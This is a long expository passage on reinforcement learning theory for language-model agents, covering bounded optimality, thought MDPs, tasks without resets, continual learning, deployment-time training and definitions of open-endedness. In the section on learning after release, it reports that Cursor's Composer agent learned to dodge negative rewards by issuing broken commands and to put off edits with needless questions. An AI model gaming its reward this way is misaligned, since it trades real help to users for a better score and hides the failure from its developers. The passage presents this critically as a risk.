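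Todorov's assumption that a controller can directly set the probabilities of the next state holds exactly for text, because the choice of token determines the next state. The assumption is unrealistic for the workshop, where no operator can choose the odds of wear.

In his 2018 review of this approach, Sergey Levine introduces an imaginary event, "the agent acted optimally", whose probability rises exponentially with reward, and works out which actions are likely given that the event occurred. In random environments, this calculation also assumes good luck, so buying a lottery ticket looks like a good decision given that the buyer got rich. Levine describes a correction that keeps the environment's probabilities fixed. A model writing text doesn't need this correction, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result.

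Computing z exactly still requires averaging over every possible ending. A trainer can estimate it from samples of the original model, but if one answer in a million solves a problem, it takes about a million samples to see one solution. Developers have therefore mostly relied on policy gradient methods, which shift the sampling towards better answers during training.

### A coding agent and its user

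When the model is given tools, some of its tokens form commands that read files, edit them or run programs. A user might then ask it to "make the checkout page load faster, and don't break anything".

| Element | During training | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| State | Files in a sandbox and the transcript | Also outside services, colleagues' edits and the user's wishes |
| Action | Tokens, some of which form commands | The same |
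| Transition | Commands run in a copy that the trainer can restore | Some effects are permanent |
| Reward | Test results at the end | None |
| Horizon | Submission or a step limit | Open |

The transitions are no longer known, because the model can't be sure what a command will print. The text so far is now the agent's history in a POMDP rather than the state. That history would be enough for choosing actions well if the agent could keep all of it.

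Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model under five methods of handling this. With one method, the agent could search a complete log of its history, and it answered 95–97% of questions correctly on a recall test, against at most 21% for methods that discarded or summarised old text. The old information was useful, but the agent had to decide when to look for it, which put it in the position of Witsenhausen's controller with limited memory.

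The horizon depends on what the modeler chooses to count as one action. A session might contain 50,000 tokens, 200 commands or a single completed job.

Developers train agents on tasks for which they can compute a reward, but deployment removes that reward. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), for example, introduces a training suite of 11,218 software repairs from 93 code repositories, each with tests that define success. It excludes tasks whose reference repair failed its own tests. The user with the slow checkout page supplies no such tests, and "don't break anything" covers many things that nobody has tested. If the user complains, the agent receives another observation, which normally changes the model's input but not its weights, so the deployed agent follows a fixed policy shaped by an earlier reward.

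A defender of the framework can answer that the reward exists but is hidden. The user's wishes become part of the state, the request becomes evidence about them, and the agent faces a POMDP with a well-defined optimal policy. I think this is mathematically correct, but it needs a prior over possible wishes and a reward for each, and nobody writes these down for a coding agent. Training may have put something similar into the network, which experiments could test.

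*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested how far the words of a task direct a trained policy. It replaced the task text and measured how often a 4-billion-parameter model kept taking actions suited to the old task. Ordinary reinforcement learning made this more common in all three environments tested and lowered the model's attention to the task text. A likely reason is that the surroundings often reveal the rewarded action during training, so reading the instruction adds little. Adding contrasts between altered tasks to the training reduced the problem and raised success in unfamiliar situations by 12.7, 4.4 and 4.1 percentage points. A written goal therefore replaces a reward only to the extent that training has taught the model to use the text.

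The horizon is also becoming less definite. Most software that runs agents leaves them idle between requests. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) describes a system that keeps an agent thinking continuously, so a message from a person is one more observation and doesn't start a new session. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI has tested a similar mode for its coding agent Codex, in which the agent creates follow-up tasks for itself and works until someone puts it "to sleep". With no last step and no discount factor, the definition of return no longer determines how to weigh this week's work against next month's.

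### The best program for a given machine

Many of a coding agent's tokens are reasoning, rather than commands or part of an answer. These tokens earn no reward and change nothing outside the agent. Classical decision theory gives no reason to produce them, because it assumes that the agent already knows everything its information implies.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian addressed this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by changing what the designer optimises. Given a machine M and a class of environments E, a *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program

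l\* = arg max V(l, M, E),

where the maximum is over all programs l that M can run, and V is the expected performance when M runs l in E. Time passes in the environment while the program computes, so slow thinking costs whatever it causes the agent to miss.

One of their examples was a mail-sorting machine. Suppose a parcel passes every two seconds, and a quick program reads the address in one second with 80% accuracy, while a careful one takes three seconds and gets 95% right. The careful program misses every second parcel because it is still reading the previous one, so it sorts only 47.5% of parcels correctly, and the quick program is better. On a computer twice as fast, the careful program takes 1.5 seconds per parcel and is better because it no longer misses any.

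The exact optimum is usually too hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard. A program is *asymptotically* bounded optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently complex problems as the best program does on the original machine. This standard allows general constructions. For example, an agent that doesn't know its deadline can run a procedure with time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. If the deadline comes after the first run, the agent can use the result of its last finished run, which took at least about a quarter of the elapsed time, so a machine four times as fast makes up the difference.

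Bounded optimality answers the objection that an MDP's environment waits while the agent thinks. Language models scored much lower at Frogger and Snake when the clock kept running while they thought. Assistants face the same problem. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes GAIA2 as a benchmark of simulated email, calendars and shopping in which new messages arrive during a task. *SCLATE* (2026) recorded one such scenario in real time, with four events arriving within 1.2 seconds. The coding agent started work on the first event, and the other three waited in a queue until it finished a step.

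The drawback is that the designer must compare whole programs, as when the environment responds to the policy. The definition also specifies which program would be best but does not explain how a learner might come to think.

### When reward makes thinking emerge

Hanna and Corrado address the learner's side with a *thought MDP*, which adds thought states and thought actions to an ordinary MDP. At each step the agent either acts on the world or takes a thought action, which changes only its thought state and yields no reward. For a reasoning model, the thought state is the text that the grader does not score.

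Their first result is that an optimal policy never thinks if rewards are never negative, the agent can always reach a positive one, and γ is below 1. If the policy took k thought actions before acting, its value would be γᵏ times the value of the thought state it ends in, so it could do better by immediately taking the action it would choose in that state.

Thinking can still appear before policy iteration reaches the optimal policy. Suppose an agent with two thought states is in a corridor with a reward of 1 at the right end and γ = 0.9. The initial policy always walks left in the first thought state and right in the second. Five steps from the goal, the expected return is 0.9⁴ = 0.656 in the second thought state and zero in the first. One step to the right wouldn't help an agent in the first thought state, because it would then turn back. Changing the thought state first gives 0.9 × 0.656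 = 0.590, so policy improvement selects that action. In later rounds the agent learns to walk right in the first thought state too, starting from the places nearest the goal. In Hanna and Corrado's ten-state version, the policy no longer used thinking by the tenth round of policy iteration.

Their theorem generalises the first round. If policy improvement replaces an action with a thought, the current policy must already have a higher value in the thought state that follows. In the proof, thinking is worth γv(s, τ′), where τ′ is the new thought state, and the improvement step chooses it only if this exceeds the value of every action, including the one the policy now takes. With γ = 0.9, a further thought must raise the value by more than 11% to be worth the delay. So reward can select useful thinking only if the initial policy already behaves better after some thoughts than after others.

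Thinking can also make a reward easier to find. Suppose an agent succeeds by chance in 1 of 1,000 attempts without a certain thought, and in 1 of 10 with it. If the agent has that thought 5% of the time, it will have the thought and then succeed in 0.5% of attempts, which is five times the 0.1% success rate without it.

Hanna and Corrado tested the condition on eleven open language models by asking them to add several four-digit numbers. Without intermediate steps, accuracy was 7.2% or less. With the running totals written into the prompt, it ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% to 96%. However, Hanna and Corrado supplied those totals, so the models had little more to do than the last addition. The result shows that the right intermediate text greatly raises a model's expected reward, but not that the model would write that text by itself. The test involved no reinforcement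 learning.

A second experiment trained a small network by imitation to walk around a 5 × 5 grid, writing "A" before heading for the lower right corner and "B" before heading for the upper left. The new task was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left, with a reward only at the end. An agent that could still use the letters learned much faster than one that couldn't. It wrote "A", walked to the first corner, wrote "B" and walked to the second. Agents without the earlier training never learned the task, whether or not they had the letters.

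The agent without letters eventually learned, which surprised Hanna and Corrado. Moving down two or three times in a row also tended to start the trip to the lower right corner, so ordinary moves could serve the same purpose as thoughts, although the agent took longer to discover this.

These results support the modest view that reward training finds and strengthens ways of thinking that earlier training has made possible in reasoning models, much as the penalised optimum reweights answers that already have some probability. The results explain less well why reasoning models keep thinking. In the theory, the agent can stop thinking once it has stored the right action for every state. But a network that does a fixed amount of computation per token can't store the answer to every sum, so it may always do better by writing out the steps. Russell and Subramanian make this point about finite machines,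 and Hanna and Corrado leave limited capacity to future work.

### Sessions without a reset

Training and testing usually reset an agent's sandbox after each task, while a user's files stay as the agent left them. In late 2026 Romain Froger and colleagues studied this difference in *No Reset*. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes how they turned SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks (*Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026), and GAIA2 into sequences in which the conversation, memory, files and effects of earlier actions carry over. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in the sequences. The team also trained agents on whole sequences, a method they call Seq-RL. This made the agents more reliable, even on kinds of task they hadn't trained on.

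Training on sequences of tasks should help because, in Bellman's equation, an action's value includes the value of the state it leads to. Resetting after each task sets that later value to zero. Suppose a quick repair passes its tests 90% of the time but leaves tangled code that cuts success on the next task to 50%, while a careful repair succeeds 85% of the time and keeps success on the next task at 85%. Training on single tasks favours the quick repair, but over two tasks the careful one averages 1.70 successes and the quick one 1.40.

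Voss reports the direction of Froger and colleagues' results but not their size, though other work from 2026 suggests that such effects can be large. Chua (2026), in *HandsOffBench*, tested agents on 32 everyday projects with linked subtasks. The best configuration fully completed 38.5% of subtasks, no configuration finished an entire project, and agents did substantially worse on subtasks inside a project than on the same ones in isolation. *SWE-Residual* (2026) started coding agents from states left by earlier work. Three agents failed 62% to 81% of the time on tasks they had completed from a clean start. Selection probably explains some of these failures, since an agent that succeeded once by luck might also fail a second clean attempt.

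Carrying state forward can help agents as well as harm them. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared persistent and reset versions of five research agents. Persistence helped all five find good solutions sooner, mostly because they reached a first valid one earlier, but it didn't consistently improve their final results. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reset data-analysis agents partway through long tasks, which helped on tasks where agents did badly without a reset and hurt where they did well. Chance alone would produce some of that pattern, because the paper grouped tasks by their scores without a reset, on the same turns that it compared. A second run tends to do better than an unusually bad first one and worse than an unusually good one.

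Separate evidence for training on sequences comes from robotics. *CRONOS* (2026) trained robot-control models with and without frequent resets of the scene, then had them perform four tasks in a row. Both groups did about equally well on the first task. On the second, in sequences seen during training, one model succeeded 40% of the time when trained with few resets and 26% when trained with the usual frequent resets. The gap was wider by the fourth task.

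Outside a laboratory, there may be no way to reset the environment. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains agents on phones, notes that fully restoring a phone takes several minutes and that nothing done on the phone can take back a social media post. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of attempts to recover from agents' mistakes and crashes, and only 19 described a full recovery. The true rate could be higher, because people may be more likely to write about failures than successes. But none of the 26 coding-agent systems in the study offered a way to compensate for effects outside the system, such as an email already sent.

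## Agents that never stop learning, from 2023

Training on whole sequences of tasks, as Froger and colleagues did, better prepares an agent for a world without resets, but the training still ends before the agent starts work. Most of the famous successes of reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. Researchers trained TD-Gammon, AlphaGo and stratospheric balloon controllers at length, then froze their policies. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this *train-then-fix* in *Position*.

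The approach looks natural in an MDP, where transition probabilities and rewards never change. The best policy stays the best, so an agent needs to learn only until it finds that policy. This is right for some problems. Behdin and colleagues accept, for example, that a program that has provably solved checkers can't win more often by learning more.

### What it means never to stop

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) call a problem *continual reinforcement learning* if the best agents never stop learning. "Stop" is hard to define, because any agent that reacts to what it sees keeps changing its behaviour. They therefore choose a set of simpler agents, called a *basis*, and say that an agent stops learning if it eventually settles on one of them.

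Suppose the workshop receives either hard or soft metal each morning, and the operator must choose a machine setting before finding out which. A matching setting earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The metal is the same as the day before with probability 0.9. Let the basis contain two agents, "always hard" and "always soft", each of which is right on half of all days in the long run. An operator who chooses the setting for the previous day's metal is right on 90% of days, the best possible rate. The problem is continual relative to this basis because this operator keeps switching between the two base agents forever, and settling on either would lower the rate to 50%.

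In symbols, let λ(h) be the action probabilities of agent λ after history h. A *learning rule* σ picks a base agent after every history. The basis *generates* λ if some learning rule gives

λ(h) = σ(h)(h) for every history h that can occur.

The agent *reaches* the basis if, after some possible history h, there is a base agent b with

λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every continuation h′ that can occur.

Continual learning is defined relative to a basis, which is a set of agents. A continual learner uses its experience to choose which agent in the basis to act as at each step, and it never settles permanently on one. A problem is continual if all its optimal agents are continual learners.

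If "copy yesterday's metal" is added to the basis, the best operator becomes a base agent and has nothing left to search for, so the same behaviour in the same world no longer counts as continual learning. Abel and colleagues prove that a change of basis can do this to almost any continual problem. They defend the definition by arguing that any definition of learning that mentions convergence needs something to converge to, and that engineers are not free to choose any basis they like. For a neural network of a given size, the natural basis is the set of all possible settings of its weights, and the learning rule is a method such as gradient descent.

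This reply is fair, but it means that "never stops learning" describes a design as well as a world. The metal problem is also an ordinary MDP whose state is yesterday's metal and whose optimal policy is to match that state.

Abel and colleagues ran a small experiment on a grid whose walls and rewards switched at random among ten versions, with a probability of 0.001 at each step. The agent couldn't see which version was active. One Q-learner used a constant step size of 0.1, and another reduced its step size towards zero, as the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires. Over 250 runs, the learner with the constant step size received more reward, a result Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

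Most research under this name uses a looser definition, in which an agent meets a series of tasks and must learn new ones without forgetting the old ones. In *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual measure of forgetting as the agent's score on a task just after training on it, minus its score on that task at the end of the series. They also point out that an agent with unlimited resources could keep all its data and train a separate model for every task. The problem is therefore hard only for agents with limited memory and computation.

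### A world bigger than the agent

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named this limit the *big world hypothesis*. It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it can represent. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast from Sequoia Capital, Sutton argues that this must be so because the world contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation. The most useful approximation is tuned to the part of the world where the agent is, so the agent has to learn again when it moves on.

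This can happen even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose the workshop has two machines, one that wears out with probability ¼ a day and one with probability ¾, and the operator switches between them every 100 days. The operator's notebook has room for only one estimate and doesn't record which machine is in use. The average over all past days converges to ½, which is always wrong by ¼, a squared error of 0.0625. An estimate that moves a tenth of the way towards each new observation is badly wrong for a week or so after each switch, but its average squared error is only about 0.023. If the notebook had room for a second estimate, the operator could learn both probabilities and then stop learning.

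Kumar et al. (2025), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that endless adaptation can be worthwhile in a stationary environment when an agent's information is limited. The agent's regret per step then typically does not shrink to zero.

A good test would therefore be an environment in which every agent always has more to learn. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) call for such an environment in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, with a small agent in a much bigger world. Lewandowski and colleagues try to get the same effect for an agent of any capacity, using cellular worlds and a measure of interactivity.

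But the usefulness of continued learning depends on more than the size of the world. The part that matters for a task may be small, as in checkers, or it may change too fast to follow. If the metal in the workshop were hard or soft at random each day, copying yesterday's setting would be right half the time, no better than keeping one setting throughout. Adaptation helps when conditions change but last long enough between changes for the agent to learn them.

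### The three dogmas

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues criticize three habits of the field, including treating learning as something that ends. They think reinforcement learning could become the paradigm for a science of intelligent agents, in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense of the methods and commitments that a science shares. It is a good candidate because it studies the whole problem of an agent pursuing a goal in an uncertain environment. They argue that the field has to change these habits to succeed.

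The first is the *environment spotlight*. Researchers can model an environment with an MDP or one of its relatives, but they have no standard mathematical model of an agent. Q-learning doesn't qualify because it is only one of many procedures an agent might follow. Abel and colleagues argue that without such a model, researchers struggle to define even "model-based" and "model-free" agents precisely, or to say anything general about how limited resources affect an agent. They want axioms and general laws for agents, and they cite Russell and Subramanian's work on bounded agents as a starting point.

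Abel and colleagues also argue against treating learning as the search for a solution. They admit that if no solution exists, it isn't clear how to measure progress or whether standard tools such as regret still apply.

"Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" proposes dropping two of the dogmas altogether. For the third, the reward hypothesis, it recommends only that designers know which axioms a goal must satisfy to be expressed as a reward, and that they stay open to other ways of expressing goals.

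### Four foundations that support one another

Bowling and Elelimy argue that these habits have lasted so long because the field's foundations depend on each other. They identify four foundations and propose a replacement for each.

| Traditional foundation | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|
| Markov decision processes | History processes, with almost no assumptions about the environment |
| A finished product, such as an optimal policy | Behaviour in response to experience |
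| Expected sum of rewards | Hindsight rationality |
| Benchmarks divided into episodes | Benchmarks with no clear Markov state and no resets |

A researcher who wants to produce an optimal policy needs a setting in which one exists, and an MDP provides it. To measure how good the policy is, the researcher runs it many times from the same start, so the benchmark needs resets. Benchmarks with resets have clear optimal policies, which makes producing one look like the obvious aim. Replacing only one of these four foundations (the aim, the MDP, the performance measure and the benchmark) doesn't work well, because the other three lead researchers back to it. Some simulated worlds, including Minecraft, have no natural end, but researchers often cut them into episodes for training. Bowling and Elelimy include DeepStack, a poker program that Bowling helped to build, among the successes that rest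 on all four foundations.

Resets are closely tied to assumptions about *ergodicity*, which in this field usually mean that the agent can always get back to where it was, or at least that early events don't matter in the long run. These assumptions make an average over time informative, because one long life samples everything that could have happened. They often fail outside the laboratory. For example, a person who has read a sentence can't return to the state of not having read it. An agent that lives once gets only one sample of its return from its starting state, however long it runs.

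They replace the MDP with the *history process*, in which the probabilities of the next observation can depend on the whole history in any way. The agent compresses its history into a limited set of internal states, and its learning rule chooses a policy over those states after each new experience. Their critique does not cover the reward. They assume that the agent's goal satisfies the five axioms under which a reward can express it.

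### Regret in the worlds an agent reaches

An agent in a history process may have no optimal policy to aim at, so Bowling and Elelimy judge it by the situations it gets into. After history hₜ, the agent faces what amounts to a new world, which starts from that history. A *deviation* φ is a systematic change to the agent's policies, such as "from now on, always use policy π". If σ is the agent's learning rule and φ(σ) the same rule with the change applied, then the *deviation regret* over T days is

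ρ = (1/T) Σₜ ( E[Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗrᵢ | φ(σ), hₜ] − E[Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗrᵢ | σ, hₜ] ).

The outer sum covers the T days. The inner sums add up rewards from day t to day t + H, where H is large enough that later rewards hardly count. Each term of the outer sum is what the agent would have gained by making the change on that day, starting from the situation it was actually in. An agent is *hindsight rational* for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them tends to zero in every environment.

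Suppose an operator always runs the machine, which is good on the first two days and worn on the next two. The deviation is "repair the machine whenever it is worn", and γ = 0.9.

| Day | Condition | Return with the deviation | Return without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 13.79 | 11.82 | 1.97 |
| 2 | Good | 13.79 | 11.82 | 1.97 |
| 3 | Worn | 12.41 | 10.00 | 2.41 |
| 4 | Worn | 12.41 | 10.00 | 2.41 |

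The regret is 2.19, the average of the last column. The machine stays worn from then on, so the regret rises towards 2.41 and this operator is not hindsight rational. An operator who already repairs worn machines has zero regret for the same deviation. In an ordinary MDP an agent could reach that point and stop learning. Bowling and Elelimy hold that an agent that must keep its regret low without assumptions about the environment has to go on learning.

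Although the agent didn't follow the deviation, it can estimate what the deviation would have earned by using a method from research on bandit problems. If the agent sometimes takes the deviation's actions by chance, it can give those occasions more weight. An operator who repairs a worn machine at random one time in ten can count each such repair ten times, which makes the estimate correct on average. The method may need an enormous amount of data, however, because the weights multiply over successive decisions. If an agent has a one in ten chance of taking the deviation's action at each decision, it has to weight a run of ten such actions by ten billion.

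Another possible objection is that an agent that had followed the deviation all along would have reached different situations. The operator who repairs worn machines, for example, doesn't face a worn one on both the third and fourth day. Bowling and Elelimy accept this but keep their definition. It measures how much the agent would have preferred to change course in the situations it did reach, which doesn't require knowing about the ones it missed. They add that some methods for learning from another policy's data involve a similar choice, and that in certain games the two kinds of regret vanish together.

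The definition also can't be used to rank agents. Two agents end up in different situations, so an agent with a regret of 1 didn't necessarily do better than an agent with a regret of 2. Bowling and Elelimy call this a fair objection and concede that leaderboards may still have to use expected return.

The problem is more serious than that concession suggests. In the earlier example of a machine with two unmarked switches, one of which destroys it, an agent that presses the wrong switch on the first day loses a return of 10. Every policy earns nothing from then on, so each later day adds zero regret, and after 1,000 days the average regret is 0.01 per day. By this measure the agent is adapting perfectly, even though it destroyed the machine. Asymptotic optimality had the same flaw. Hindsight rationality was meant for worlds without resets, where irreversible mistakes matter most, so it needs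 to be combined with another standard.

### Learning after release

Behdin and colleagues apply the argument to commercial systems. They define *measurable deployment* as a setting in which a system is too limited to find an optimal policy but still receives a trustworthy reward after release. They argue that the best agents in such settings keep learning, because the world keeps changing in four ways. The system's own actions change it, as when recommendations alter people's tastes. Outside events such as seasons and wear also change it. The system's owners may revise its goals, and situations arise that training didn't cover.

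One of their two main examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on data about which suggestions people accept or reject. According to Behdin and colleagues, the method is a policy gradient, which needs data from the current policy, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor says the new model "makes 21% fewer suggestions while having 28% higher accept rate".

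If both figures are relative changes, they nearly cancel. Suppose people used to accept 25 of every 100 suggestions. The new model makes 79 suggestions instead of 100, and people accept 32% of them, which is again about 25. Rejected suggestions fall from 75 to 54. Programmers therefore got about as much help with fewer interruptions, which is an improvement, but they didn't get 28% more useful suggestions.

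The other example is Lyft, whose system decides which driver to send to which rider. Each match moves a driver across the city and so changes the matches available later. Lyft's paper, *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023), describes an algorithm that estimates in real time the value of having a driver at each time and place. Lyft tested it in large and small regions and introduced it everywhere in 2021. The paper gives the additional revenue as over $30 million a year, an annualised figure "based on our internal estimation models". This is a projection from experiments, although Behdin and colleagues report it as revenue the algorithm generated.

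Lyft's evidence is still stronger, because the company alternated between policies in live service, which helps separate the effect of the algorithm from changes in demand. But both companies reported on their own products, and both compared a whole new system with what came before. Neither headline figure isolates the value of continued learning, which would require comparing the new system with the same system after its learning was switched off. Behdin and colleagues make that kind of comparison only in simulation, with a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A fixed policy fails as the friction builds up, while a learner keeps the pendulum under control.

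The companies' practice also makes it harder to distinguish continual learning from frequent retraining. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule, but they object that people usually decide when it happens, even though the agent could work out for itself when and how to update. Cursor Tab is a borderline case by that standard, because the company releases its updates in batches.

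A fixed policy has the advantage that engineers can test it thoroughly before release. But Behdin and colleagues argue that it becomes unsafe as conditions drift from those it was trained on, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. Continued learning is risky too. According to daily.dev's summary of a later post by Cursor, the company retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions and updates it every five hours. Users kept 2.28% more of its edits, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken commands, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Agents usually exploit a grader's weaknesses before release, when developers can still look for the problem, but an agent that keeps learning can find new exploits at any time while people are using it.

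### Whether fixed weights prevent learning

Unlike Cursor's products, most language models keep the same weights from release until the next version, and Sutton regards this as disqualifying. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, he says of such models that "the weights never change", and finds it strange that anyone expects expert ability from a system that no longer learns. Javed adds that giving a model more context changes its state but not the model itself.

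The opposing argument starts from the definition of an agent as a function from histories to actions. A network with fixed weights that reads its whole conversation is such a function, and a fixed function can learn. For example, the optimal agent that tried an unknown option once, then stayed with it after a success and left it after a failure, followed a fixed rule. The Kalman filter also uses a fixed formula to continually update its estimate.

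Under the 2023 definition, both sides can therefore be right about the same model. If the basis is the set of all weight settings, a released model has stopped learning because it has settled on one of them. But the same model may keep switching between elements of the basis, and so keep learning, for as long as it runs if the basis is a set of simple behaviours that ignore the conversation. Jake Beck said on TalkRL in 2025 that training can produce learning procedures as well as skills, so a network could learn to plan and adapt without anyone designing those abilities. Beck gave language models as an example, and found it odd that Sutton warns researchers against building in structure and then proposes an architecture with a lot of it.

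The definition doesn't determine how well a fixed model adapts in practice. By late 2026, released models often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, and language models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and is therefore incapable of real discovery. These results count against that claim, one of his stronger ones, and at least in mathematics it is no longer tenable.

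Sutton's narrower argument holds up better. He points out in the podcast that the rules of Go and mathematics are known in advance, and that the proof language Lean shows exactly what each step of a proof leads to. In the terms of optimal control, these are planning problems with a given model. He thinks the field has yet to build an agent that learns a model of an unfamiliar world from its own experience and then plans with it. Javed gives the example of people who lose their internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. A fixed network could match this only if its training had already given it a way to learn such things, and if it could draw on years of experience. Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a finite context is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which past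 actions led to a reward.

Updating the weights has its own well-known problem, *catastrophic forgetting*. A network that adjusts all its weights to fit one new example damages what it learned before. Cursor avoids this by averaging over many users. Javed objects that someone who wants to teach a model something personal would then be competing with 100,000 other people.

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, another AI company, to found Oak Lab and work on this problem. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two remedies. One gives every weight its own step size, which the network also learns, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The other, *continual backprop*, keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety a network starts with. *The Oak Architecture*, a NeurIPS abstract for a lecture by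 Sutton, describes a complete agent along these lines. It learns a model of its world, forms its own abstractions and keeps updating every part of itself.

The evidence for this programme is still thin. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Oak Lab's first research post compares a method with learned step sizes against standard gradient descent, and finds that it detects the real pattern in noisy data while the standard method fits the noise. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that this is impossible today, since just keeping that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He also does not think an existing language model could simply adopt the new methods, because they have to learn how to learn while they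 learn everything else. A fair test on language would therefore mean training a new model from the beginning.

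## Agents that are not given a goal in advance, from 2024

An agent that never stops learning can still have a reward that somebody chose for it. Bellman listed knowledge of the objective among control theory's tacit assumptions, and every version of the workshop so far has relied on that assumption. Biological evolution seems to work without an objective, since it keeps producing new kinds of organism although nobody set it a task. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in computers, call such systems *open-ended*. Machine learning researchers have recently tried to define the term precisely.

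### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as inventions, research papers or strategies for a game. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts artifact number T with an expected error of ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

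- *Novelty:* for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- *Learnability:* whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

The novelty condition requires that something harder to predict always comes later, and the learnability condition requires that seeing more of the past always makes prediction easier. A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because later frames are no harder to predict once the observer has learned the odds. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition.

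AlphaGo's successive strategies meet both conditions for expert players, who found its moves surprising and played better after studying them. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in them. Some systems are open-ended only for a while. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, gained few new abilities after about a month of training.

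However, a system can meet both conditions without achieving anything. Suppose a counter moves up or down by 1 each day on the toss of a coin. On day t, the best prediction of its position on day T is its present position, and the expected squared error is T − t. This error grows with T and shrinks as t increases, so the counter is open-ended forever. Hughes and colleagues let the observer's measure of error determine what is interesting, so an observer who finds the counter uninteresting would have to choose a different measure.

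### Information that pays

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make the related objection that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable strategies without getting better at anything. Their definition therefore includes a reward. It covers bandit problems, in which the environment does not change from step to step and the agent repeatedly picks an action whose average reward depends on an unknown quantity θ.

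The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to expect that much reward:

B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A with expected reward at least ρ.

Here I(θ; A) is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the chosen action A reveals about θ. If one of eight levers gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, always pulling the right lever requires 3 bits, while an expected reward of ⅛ requires none. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards over T steps grow at least in proportion to T.

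The eight levers never require more than 3 bits, so they fail the test, as does every bandit with finitely many actions. A bandit with infinitely many levers also fails if their values are drawn independently from one distribution, because after T trials the agent has tried at most T levers, and picking the best of those takes at most log T bits.

Zhu and Van Roy's example of an environment that passes is the *insatiable linear bandit*. It is like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The agent turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. Only about 16% of switches have positive values, so an agent that turns them on blindly can expect a negative reward.

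In this environment, the bit-equivalent can be calculated exactly. Finding switches whose average value is m above the usual −1 takes at least m²/2 nats per switch turned on (a nat is 1.44 bits), and each of these switches adds an average of m − 1 to the reward. The information needed per unit of reward is lowest at m = 2, where it is 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. An expected reward of 100 therefore requires about 290 bits, and there is no limit to how much more the agent can usefully learn.

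The main theorem is that an agent can keep learning at the required rate by considering only the first m switches and raising m over time. At each step it uses *Thompson sampling*, which means it draws a plausible value for each of these switches from its current beliefs and turns on those with positive values. Without the limit m, Thompson sampling fails badly, because for every 1,000 untested switches the agent would turn on about 159 and lose about 159 units of reward. If m is fixed, the agent can never use more than m bits. A version with rewards of only 0 or 1 is still open-ended, so the reward doesn't have to grow forever.

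The two definitions would classify AlphaGo differently. By Hughes and colleagues' definition, it is open-ended to a human observer, who sees it make discoveries endlessly. It is not open-ended by Zhu and Van Roy's definition. If a complete strategy counts as one action, Go has finitely many actions, so its bit-equivalent is bounded. For play under known rules it is zero, because a player who knows the rules lacks only computation, not information about the environment. Conversely, after a million switches, the insatiable bandit is still open-ended by Zhu and Van Roy's definition, but not by Hughes and colleagues' if the observer is a person who can't remember a million values and so no longer learns from a longer history.

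Both definitions still require someone to specify what matters, through either a reward or the observer's measure of error. *A Matter of Time* (2026) is stricter, requiring that an open-ended agent be able to change the variables and rules that define what is relevant to it. An agent that only adjusts within an existing repertoire is merely adaptive. The agent with the switches would count as adaptive, since neither the row of switches nor the rule for adding up their values ever changes.

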